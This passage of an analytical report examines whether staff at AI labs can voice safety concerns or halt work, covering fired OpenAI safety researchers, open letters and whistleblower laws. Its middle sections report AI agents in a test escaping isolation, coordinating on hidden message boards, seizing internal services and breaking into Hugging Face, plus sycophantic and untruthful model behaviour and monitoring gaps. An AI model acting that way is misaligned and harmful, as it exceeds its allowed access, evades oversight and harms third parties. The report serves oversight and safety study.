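Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers during a test. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

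The two sides disagree about the reasons. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later added that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

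| | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's e-mail | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened a sensitive e-mail by accident |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |

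In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that Wang told the executive about the e-mail within minutes. They deny being the source of a press report about OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. They write that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way.

Both accounts could be partly true. Much of Korbak's and Balesni's safety work consisted of sharing information with outsiders, so OpenAI could have fired them for how they shared it while they experienced the firing as punishment for the work itself. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what each of them disclosed and what the rules were at the time. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing details about former employees.

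The effect on remaining staff depends on what they believe happened. An employee who knows exactly which documents she may show to METR can be discreet and still consult its experts, but if she is unsure, she can protect herself only by telling them less. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set out clear rules. Wang went further and wrote that the message to everyone still at the company was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

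An OpenAI research leader rejected this in an internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors at the company and preserving the ability to monitor models.

The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but they are the only source for this, and they had a dispute with the company. They also wrote that until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which is evidence that OpenAI had not always rewarded silence. Like Pierson, they combined serious criticism with expressions of loyalty, saying they were immensely proud to have been part of the team and calling the company's mission central to their lives. They addressed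 the letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee.

### What anonymous employees report

Staff kept talking to reporters after the dismissals. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the technical problems could be fixed, while others thought companies should stop training new models entirely.

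Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The company also said that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had already delayed one model's pretraining to improve security.

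The report describes open argument inside the companies, whereas in the planning meeting every engineer said the schedule was fine. It doesn't show how freely people could argue with those in charge. The sources' anonymity suggests that at least some expected trouble if named, though perhaps only for discussing confidential models. People who contact a reporter are also probably more worried than their colleagues.

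A survey from October seems to offer firmer evidence that staff stay silent. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said it had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

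This survey is weak evidence about AI labs. It comes from a marketing agency, Movchan Agency, and it is unknown how many people answered or how the agency recruited them. "AI workers" could include people at many kinds of company. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count.

In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 85% of people in ordinary jobs recalled staying silent in a similar way, so even a perfect sample would not show that AI workers are unusually silent. The equity figure is more interesting because few workers elsewhere have as much equity to lose, but confirming it would require a survey with a known sample.

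### Employees who speak openly and stay

Several senior employees at AI labs have talked about the risk of extinction under their own names. If labs rewarded people for playing down danger, ambitious employees would have reason to avoid the subject. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

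One top manager at Nokia did not dare to criticize Symbian in public. Hubinger said something much more damaging about his employer's main safety problem while the company was preparing to go public.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, responded to Coxon in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". At NASA, by contrast, engineers thought the shuttle far riskier than managers did. Marks's account also conflicts with Bénabou's prediction that denial spreads mainly from managers to workers.

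Marks's impression differed from that of the employees who called their executives out of touch. Both could be right if senior researchers worry most while the executives above them worry less. Alternatively, executives may fear extinction in the abstract but pay too little attention to a particular model, or employees may infer a lack of concern from decisions they disagree with.

The fear seems to be more than a display for colleagues. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate, when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. These are guesses about something that has never happened, and other serious researchers put the chance near zero.

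The largest public statement was "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed it by the end of July, and more than 1,300 by September. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signers from OpenAI, roughly three in ten. The letter popularized the term "pacing", which Wang had coined.

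Employees could sign "Pacing the Frontier" without defying their employer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, and that pacing AI as models become more capable was in everyone's interest. An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore agreeing with her chief executive. The letter also asked a government for help, whereas the "Right to Warn" signers of 2024 had asked for protection from their own companies. The growth from 13 signers to more than 1,300 shows that it had become acceptable to express worry, but it isn't good evidence that it had become acceptable to criticize one's own lab.

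All this counts heavily against the simplest version of the thesis, at least for extinction risk at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence on whether employees speak up about specific faults. An employee could say openly that AI might kill everyone within ten years and still keep quiet about an insecure test environment for the new model, since the general warning won't delay next week's launch but reporting the fault might.

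### Whether staying in front is now the sign of commitment

In the heater company model, a manager could admire an engineer's worry but doubt her commitment when she asks for a pause. An AI lab could work similarly if commitment there means believing that the lab must stay ahead of less careful rivals. Staff could then voice their fears without seeming disloyal while the work continued.

The public statements of 2026 fit this idea fairly well.

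| Position | Who took it | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause extinction | Hubinger and Marks | Employed |
| Labs should have tools to slow down together | Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" | Employed |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | Employed |
| OpenAI is not careful enough | Robinson | Had resigned |
| Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI acts responsibly | Coxon | Had resigned |
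| Companies should stop training new models | Some of the sources of Mills | Anonymous |

Employees spoke openly about the danger, but people who rejected their own company's course did so anonymously or after leaving. A penalty for asking a lab to stop would produce this pattern, but so would resignations by people who faced no penalty, because someone who thinks her employer should stop has a good reason to leave. The table also covers only a few well-known cases.

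Someone can fear AI and keep working on it without being inconsistent. Marks explained that labs continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible developers would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Some people still find this position indefensible. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from Anthropic's current staff more shocking than Coxon's resignation.

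Suppose two labs, A and B, are equally likely to build superhuman AI first. Staff at A think it would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if A built it and 20% if B did, and that racing adds 3 percentage points whoever wins. If A keeps competing, the risk is 18%. If A drops out, B builds it without hurrying and the risk is 20%. If both agree to slow down, the risk is 15%. Someone at A who holds these beliefs should fear disaster, sign a letter calling for a joint slowdown and keep working at A.

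But staff at B may believe the same about themselves. Suppose both labs are equally careful, with a risk of 15% each. Racing raises the risk to 18%, and it would fall back to 15% if either lab dropped out. Each group thinks it is lowering the risk by 2 points by staying, but together they raise it by 3. Even if A's beliefs are right, the argument for staying fails if racing adds more than 5 points.

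Labs have serious reasons to think they can't stop alone. A company that withdrew could not make its competitors wait. American labs and officials fear that stopping alone would let China take the lead, since freely available models there are catching up. A lab that stopped would also lose access to the newest models, which its safety researchers want to study and hope to use to make later models safer. Some labs have also asked for limits on themselves. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development in June 2026, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has supported binding rules. Such rules would put a lab at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone, since its rivals would have to follow them too.

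Coxon accepted that the race was real, but he thought a company would need extraordinary confidence that no better path existed before it entered the final stretch. He told Axios that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the weakest part of the argument for pushing ahead is the estimate of how much worse the rivals would be. That estimate is hard to check, and a high one lets people keep their jobs without feeling guilty.

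It is much less certain that labs reward this belief than that people hold it. None of these accounts shows that Anthropic promotes employees for thinking it must lead, or holds them back for doubting it. The agreement could also come from who applies, because people who want a careful company to win will apply to the one they consider careful. Coxon, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

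A lab could test whether fear of a rival is what keeps staff going by asking them to write down now what the rival would have to do before they would support slowing down. By October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed the plan, so some of those conditions might soon be met. If they are, employees who meant what they wrote would support a slower pace. Those who instead found a new reason to continue were probably not motivated by fear of the rival.

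## When warnings did and did not stop work at AI labs

People can sign a letter in favor of a slowdown without interrupting anyone's work. An employee who sees something odd in a running experiment has to choose right then between stopping it, which would lose colleagues' results, and letting it continue, which may be dangerous. On 27 June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI faced that choice and let a test continue. Two weeks later, AI agents taking the same test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

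### From the first sign to the first stop

OpenAI tested how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in isolated computing environments with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents weren't supposed to contact one another or reach the internet, but agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on 26 August 2026.

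| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| About 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | They probed OpenAI's research network | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
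| 4–5 July | They overloaded an internal service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and took it offline |
| 7–8 July | They built a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had just restarted its security tests |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | No known response at OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
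| 19–20 July | They took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | After another alert, OpenAI began stopping the test, connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The on-call decision came 32 days after the first sighting, which OpenAI dated to roughly 26 May. OpenAI took its first protective action 40 days after the sighting, began to stop the test after 54 days and stopped all work with the main model after 60. Because the starting date is approximate, each figure could be off by a few days.

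The sighting in May doesn't seem to have prompted any of these steps. OpenAI acted on 5 July because a service had broken down, and its repairs happened to erase the agents' message board. Discovering the attack also involved some luck, because the activity that set off the alert on 19 July was in OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI was also sometimes slow to tell outsiders. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, the company also kept quiet about a model turning a wiki page into another message board. Neither account establishes when staff first noticed, so the delay from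 first sign to action can't be calculated.

For much of this time, nobody at OpenAI was watching closely. METR (2026), which examined the agents' behavior with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had always monitored its "highest risk workloads" closely, but the automated monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on this test. OpenAI estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But its on-call staff had learned about the message board 14 days before the break-in, so an earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test.

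### Why the test continued in June

OpenAI published very little about its employees' reasoning. Its technical report runs to 37 pages, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), but it covers the on-call decision in one sentence: the staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". OpenAI didn't say why they gave this advice, whom they consulted, or whether the team that noticed the agents in May told anyone else.

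The outside review doesn't fill this gap because it concerned the agents' behavior from 7 to 13 July, a period that began ten days after the on-call decision. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined this period as in scope.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post that they "should have". The staff on call did not know what would happen in July. They saw signs of hacking during a test of hacking, so the alert may have seemed much less alarming than it does now.

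Unclear ownership is the explanation with the most support. One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the agents had internet access, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the company as knowing. On-call staff learned in June that agents were using a message board to move around the network. The leaders who handled the July outage knew that agents had taken over a service, but OpenAI says they didn't know the message board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. This resembles the heater company, where each team knows one fact that isn't very alarming alone.

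It is still surprising, because only eight days separated the on-call decision from the July response. Either the on-call staff did not pass on what they had found or the leaders did not see why it mattered. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving agents and who can stop a run. The company therefore seems to think responsibility was unclear. But a company may find it easier to blame a procedure than a person, so the remedies are weak evidence about the cause.

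OpenAI also seems to have lacked a clear rule for stopping. It had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but the advice that a stop was "not required" suggests that the test would continue unless someone found a reason to stop it. Under the new rules for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop to those who want to continue. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove the case for stopping and could not.

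An invented example shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Suppose one alert in 50 comes from a real escape, each pause costs $20,000 and each escape costs $10 million. Staff who needed proof of danger would rarely pause work, because 98% of alerts are harmless. But pausing after all 50 alerts would cost $1 million and prevent $10 million in damage, if the pause for the real escape came in time.

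The new rules were soon tested by a real escape. On 20 September, an internal research model contacted an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept working until someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. Whoever acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the shutdown had worked. The response was still much faster than in the summer, but the new rules were not the only reason. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, and the staff on call presumably remembered the Hugging Face incident.

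Habituation is plausible but harder to show. OpenAI describes cheating by AI models as a long-standing problem, so its staff had probably seen a lot of it. However, on-call staff could have dismissed signs of hacking during a hacking test the first time they saw them. NASA's records show the same damage returning on flight after flight while the accepted limit rose, whereas OpenAI's published timeline contains one sighting in May and one alert in June, and different people may have dealt with each.

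Competition probably wasn't the immediate reason for continuing. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch date depended on it. In August, the company paused some work on its models only days after Anthropic insisted it had no need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So OpenAI was willing to lose some time to its main rival, at least after an attack had become public. Competition could still have contributed earlier, if it led the company to put engineers on new models instead of securing the test environment.

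Nothing OpenAI published shows that anyone kept the test going to avoid looking obstructive. An engineer might have had that motive, since halting a colleague's experiment over a false alarm will annoy the colleague, but she would have given the same advice if she thought the test was safe or doubted that she had the authority to stop it. The safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed wrote that staff had been able to disagree openly until then, which counts somewhat against the idea that anyone feared looking obstructive.

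Messages and logs from the time could do much more to separate these causes.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Logs in which staff closed many similar alerts, with less investigation each time |
| Unclear ownership | Messages in which people who knew about the agents assumed that another team was handling them |
| No rule for stopping | On-call staff looked for written criteria on 27 June and found none that applied |
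| Competition | Messages that gave a deadline or a rival as a reason to continue |
| Wish not to look obstructive | A private message expressing worry from someone who then advised continuing |

Interviews would help too, particularly if investigators spoke to each person separately and asked how colleagues had treated anyone who stopped an earlier run. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. With that access, investigators could explain why agents misbehave, but they would also need the staff's messages to explain why people let the agents continue.

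### How good scores outweighed testers' unease about GPT-4o

OpenAI was more forthcoming about its earlier decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

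In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it came to release a sycophantic update. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

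This happened even though the testers spoke up and the people in charge considered what they said. The testers may have lost the argument because they had only an impression to set against measurements, much like Boisjoly when he could not quantify his worry about cold seals. "Slightly off" is also a mild phrase, and it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the testers were only slightly worried or had toned down a stronger objection.

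The good scores deserved less weight than they received, because OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious hidden flaw. If no test measures that flaw, good scores might appear for 80% of flawed updates and 95% of sound ones. Good scores should then reduce the estimated chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 9%. Now suppose that testers feel uneasy about 60% of flawed updates and 15% of sound ones, whatever the scores. Their unease should raise the estimate to about 27%:

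(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 27%

The users' approval was even less reassuring, since people may enjoy flattery. OpenAI thought it might have caused part of the problem by training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The model had learned to please users for much the same reason that workers in Prendergast's theory learn to agree with their boss. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the numbers were good.

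### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had better evidence when it considered GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to launch in October 2026. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the limits of its task and the other of whether it truthfully reported what it had done. At the end of September, the company confirmed that it had dropped the launch (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026).

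OpenAI made a real sacrifice in cancelling Astra 6.1. The news came just before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson expected people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of dangerous models. OpenAI still kept part of its investment, because it planned to build later versions on the same underlying model.

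OpenAI had a technical reason, as well as a commercial one, to tolerate some persistence in its models, because a model that stops at every obstacle is less useful. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

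The cancellation doesn't prove that OpenAI's standard was strict. Jackson also describes a British government test of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, although it often seemed to realize it was in one. Comparing each new model with the last can catch a sudden decline in safety, but a new model could pass and still be dangerous if its predecessor was dangerous too.

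OpenAI stopped other work that year. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted its large training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the attack. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in late September and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

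In a separate episode, OpenAI halted internal access to a model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions. The model was told to report some results only on Slack, but it submitted them to a public project. IT Brief UK reports that the company added new tests and rebuilt part of its monitoring before allowing limited use again. So OpenAI's staff did treat some odd agent behavior as a problem.

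### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. Dario Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment.

The delay may do little to slow AI development overall. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the 42 days that Anthropic is waiting. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime, and the announcement doesn't require rivals to wait.

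Amodei's stated aim was to make the next model safer, so the delay is better judged by what Anthropic fixes before January. The delay could also be partly a way to signal commitment, since people at Anthropic respect concern about AI risk and a six-week wait shows that concern without giving up much. Waiting longer if the security work were unfinished in January would be stronger evidence of the company's priorities.

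### What made it easier to stop

Stopping the Astra launch and Anthropic's training run did not interrupt a running experiment, because neither had begun. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI also had a chance to stop GPT-4o before its release. With Astra, the company had measured the faults that worried it, so its safety staff could point to two poor results, while the GPT-4o testers could offer only their impressions.

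Authority mattered too. Anthropic had no alarming test result, but its chief executive wanted the delay, so no engineer had to persuade him. At OpenAI in June, the advice came from whoever was on call. Someone in that position can stop one test but may have to justify it to more senior colleagues afterwards.

By autumn, caution had also become easier to defend. Altman had endorsed a slowdown in September, so an employee who recommended cancelling Astra was agreeing with the chief executive. In the heater company model, people lose less by raising an alarm when managers associate caution with commitment, and these decisions fit that prediction. They fit equally well with the simpler explanation that OpenAI's leaders may have thought the danger was greater after agents had attacked a real company.

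Readers can't use these four decisions to separate the effects of better tests, senior support and a recent scandal, because both successful stops came after July 2026. Publicity also distorts the comparison, because a company has good reason to announce a launch it cancelled for safety, but outsiders rarely hear about a test that continued after an alert unless it ends badly. An investigator would need to see OpenAI's other alerts from that spring, including those that staff correctly ignored, to find out whether the June decision was unusual.

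### Whether AI companies are normalizing deviance

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had warned about such decisions in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025). He argued that AI companies were repeating the pattern Vaughan had found at NASA. The companies know that models don't reliably follow instructions and that attackers can manipulate them, but let models take consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax human oversight. Rehberger thought they were mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

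Some of the evidence fits his argument. OpenAI's staff had discussed flattery for some time without adding a test for it to the launch process. In 2026, training continued after a team saw agents reach the internet without permission. According to The Decoder, METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

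However, a fault can be common without people having accepted it. At NASA, managers cited earlier safe flights as a reason to fly again with burned seals. No published message shows OpenAI staff citing the harmless weeks after May as a reason to continue the test, so poor communication could explain that period just as well. Rehberger was also mainly concerned that companies trust AI products too much, whereas OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards from an internal test and relied on isolation to contain the agents.

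After July, OpenAI tightened its rules and cancelled a model that broke its limits too readily, which is evidence against a steady slide toward lower standards. But organizations often become stricter after a public failure. NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger and later came to accept foam strikes, one of which destroyed Columbia. Staff will find the 30-minute rule harder to follow once they have paused many experiments for alerts that turned out to be harmless.

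## Which remedies make it easier to object or to stop

OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets on-call staff pause a run without first proving that it is dangerous. Other remedies make it less awkward to voice a doubt before that point, or protect people afterwards if their warning annoyed a manager. Few remedies have been rigorously tested, and most of the evidence comes from hospitals, aviation and student experiments.

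### Making an objection cheaper

A manager can ask for private estimates before anyone speaks. At the heater company, everyone could write on a card the chance that a heater will catch fire in its first year, and the manager could read out the numbers without names. If three of the ten people write 20%, each engineer who found a scorched casing learns that two others are worried, and nobody has had to speak against the schedule.

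The Delphi method is a longer version of this. Experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. A single round takes minutes and can correct pluralistic ignorance, but in a team of four, colleagues may guess who gave an estimate of 20%.

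The psychologist Gary Klein proposed another exercise in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed badly and to spend a few minutes writing down why. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete. Because the leader has asked everyone for reasons, giving one doesn't suggest disloyalty, and a clever one may even impress people.

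A 1989 experiment measured how many explanations people gave, and of what kind, when they imagined that an outcome had already happened. Klein cites it as evidence that this makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for an outcome, but the experiment couldn't show whether those explanations were right. In a later test, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had students evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The exercise reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods of criticism did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the study doesn't show that people make better decisions afterwards.

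Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. The appointment protects the speaker, since everyone knows she was told to object, but it also gives the group a reason to ignore her. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared appointed and sincere dissenters in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking, while devil's advocates tended to make people think of more support for the view they already held. A manager who knows that one engineer is worried should therefore ask that engineer to speak instead of appointing someone else to object.

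Aviation has a confidential reporting system for people who would rather not speak up in a meeting. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The FAA then started a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA has run the program since 1976.

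Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report safety problems to NASA, where analysts remove their names before sharing the reports. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, although this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, so the system clearly gets people to report. It is much harder to show how many accidents it has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. Analysts also have to read all those reports. It would be harder to protect people's identities in a similar system for AI companies, since perhaps only a dozen employees know about a particular test.

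Researchers have also tried to train people to speak up. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed 14 such programs, mostly for hospital staff, and found mixed results. In a larger trial with more than 1,000 teams at a global healthcare company, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) encouraged some managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings about each employee's needs. Those managers' employees reported more psychological safety. Feeling safe is only a step toward reporting a fault, though, and the trial didn't test whether a dangerous project stopped sooner.

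### Changing what counts as commitment

Microsoft tried to change what its employees thought the company valued. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems. A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, concluded in 2024 that the company's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. Chief executive Satya Nadella then told staff that when security conflicted with another priority, they should "do security". Microsoft tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals, and in August 2024 it made security part of every employee's performance review.

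In the heater model, this would make an engineer who delays a product to fix a flaw look more committed, but it would also give others a reason to imitate her concern. An employee can complete a course and describe it well in her review without ever delaying anything. The review would be more informative if managers had to record which launches they postponed and what happened to the people who asked for the delay.

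There is little independent evidence about the policy's results. The government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, so the panel that had criticized Microsoft could not check the company's progress. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organizations, after a first patch failed to fix them completely. One incident doesn't show that the policy failed, because employees wrote much of the software long before 2024 and attackers improve too. Microsoft could learn more by comparing how long its teams took to act on internal warnings before and after the change.

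### Protecting the person who speaks

Laws can reduce what employees lose by speaking up, but how much they help depends on who they cover and what counts as a danger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is the main American law written for AI companies. The EU has a reporting channel for its AI Act, and Congress has considered a federal bill.

| | Who can report | What they can report | Status |
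|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents; other employees for violations of law | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of law | In force since January 2026 |
| EU channel | People with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors and shareholders | Violations of the AI Act and related dangers | Open since November 2025; protection against retaliation since August 2026 |
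| Federal bill | AI employees, and contractors in one version | Substantial and specific dangers to health, safety or national security; violations of law | Proposed |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control.

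This threshold is very high for an emerging risk. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it could discourage people from reporting, because they can't easily calculate how much harm a new danger might do. An OpenAI employee who saw agents probing the company's network in June would have had to judge whether the probing could lead to $1 billion in damage. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

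The law requires large companies to let covered employees report a danger anonymously if they believe in good faith that it exists. But to win a retaliation case, an employee needs "reasonable cause" for that belief. LawAI points out that someone could therefore report properly and still be unprotected if her identity leaked. An engineer with only a vague early concern, such as that the plastic smells wrong, might be in that position.

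The channel is well designed in other ways. The company must tell the employee each month what it has done about her report. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, so a manager who would have softened the warning can't easily keep it from the board. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

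That rule could matter because companies often give another reason for dismissing someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the two events were unrelated, a claim that outsiders can hardly check.

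SB 53 would probably have done less for the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. Korbak and Balesni said the company objected to how they communicated with outside safety organizations. The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it would not cover a disclosure to METR. It also excludes contractors, whom labs often hire to test models. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* describes how the final version became weaker than earlier drafts, partly because it lost a provision on outside auditing.

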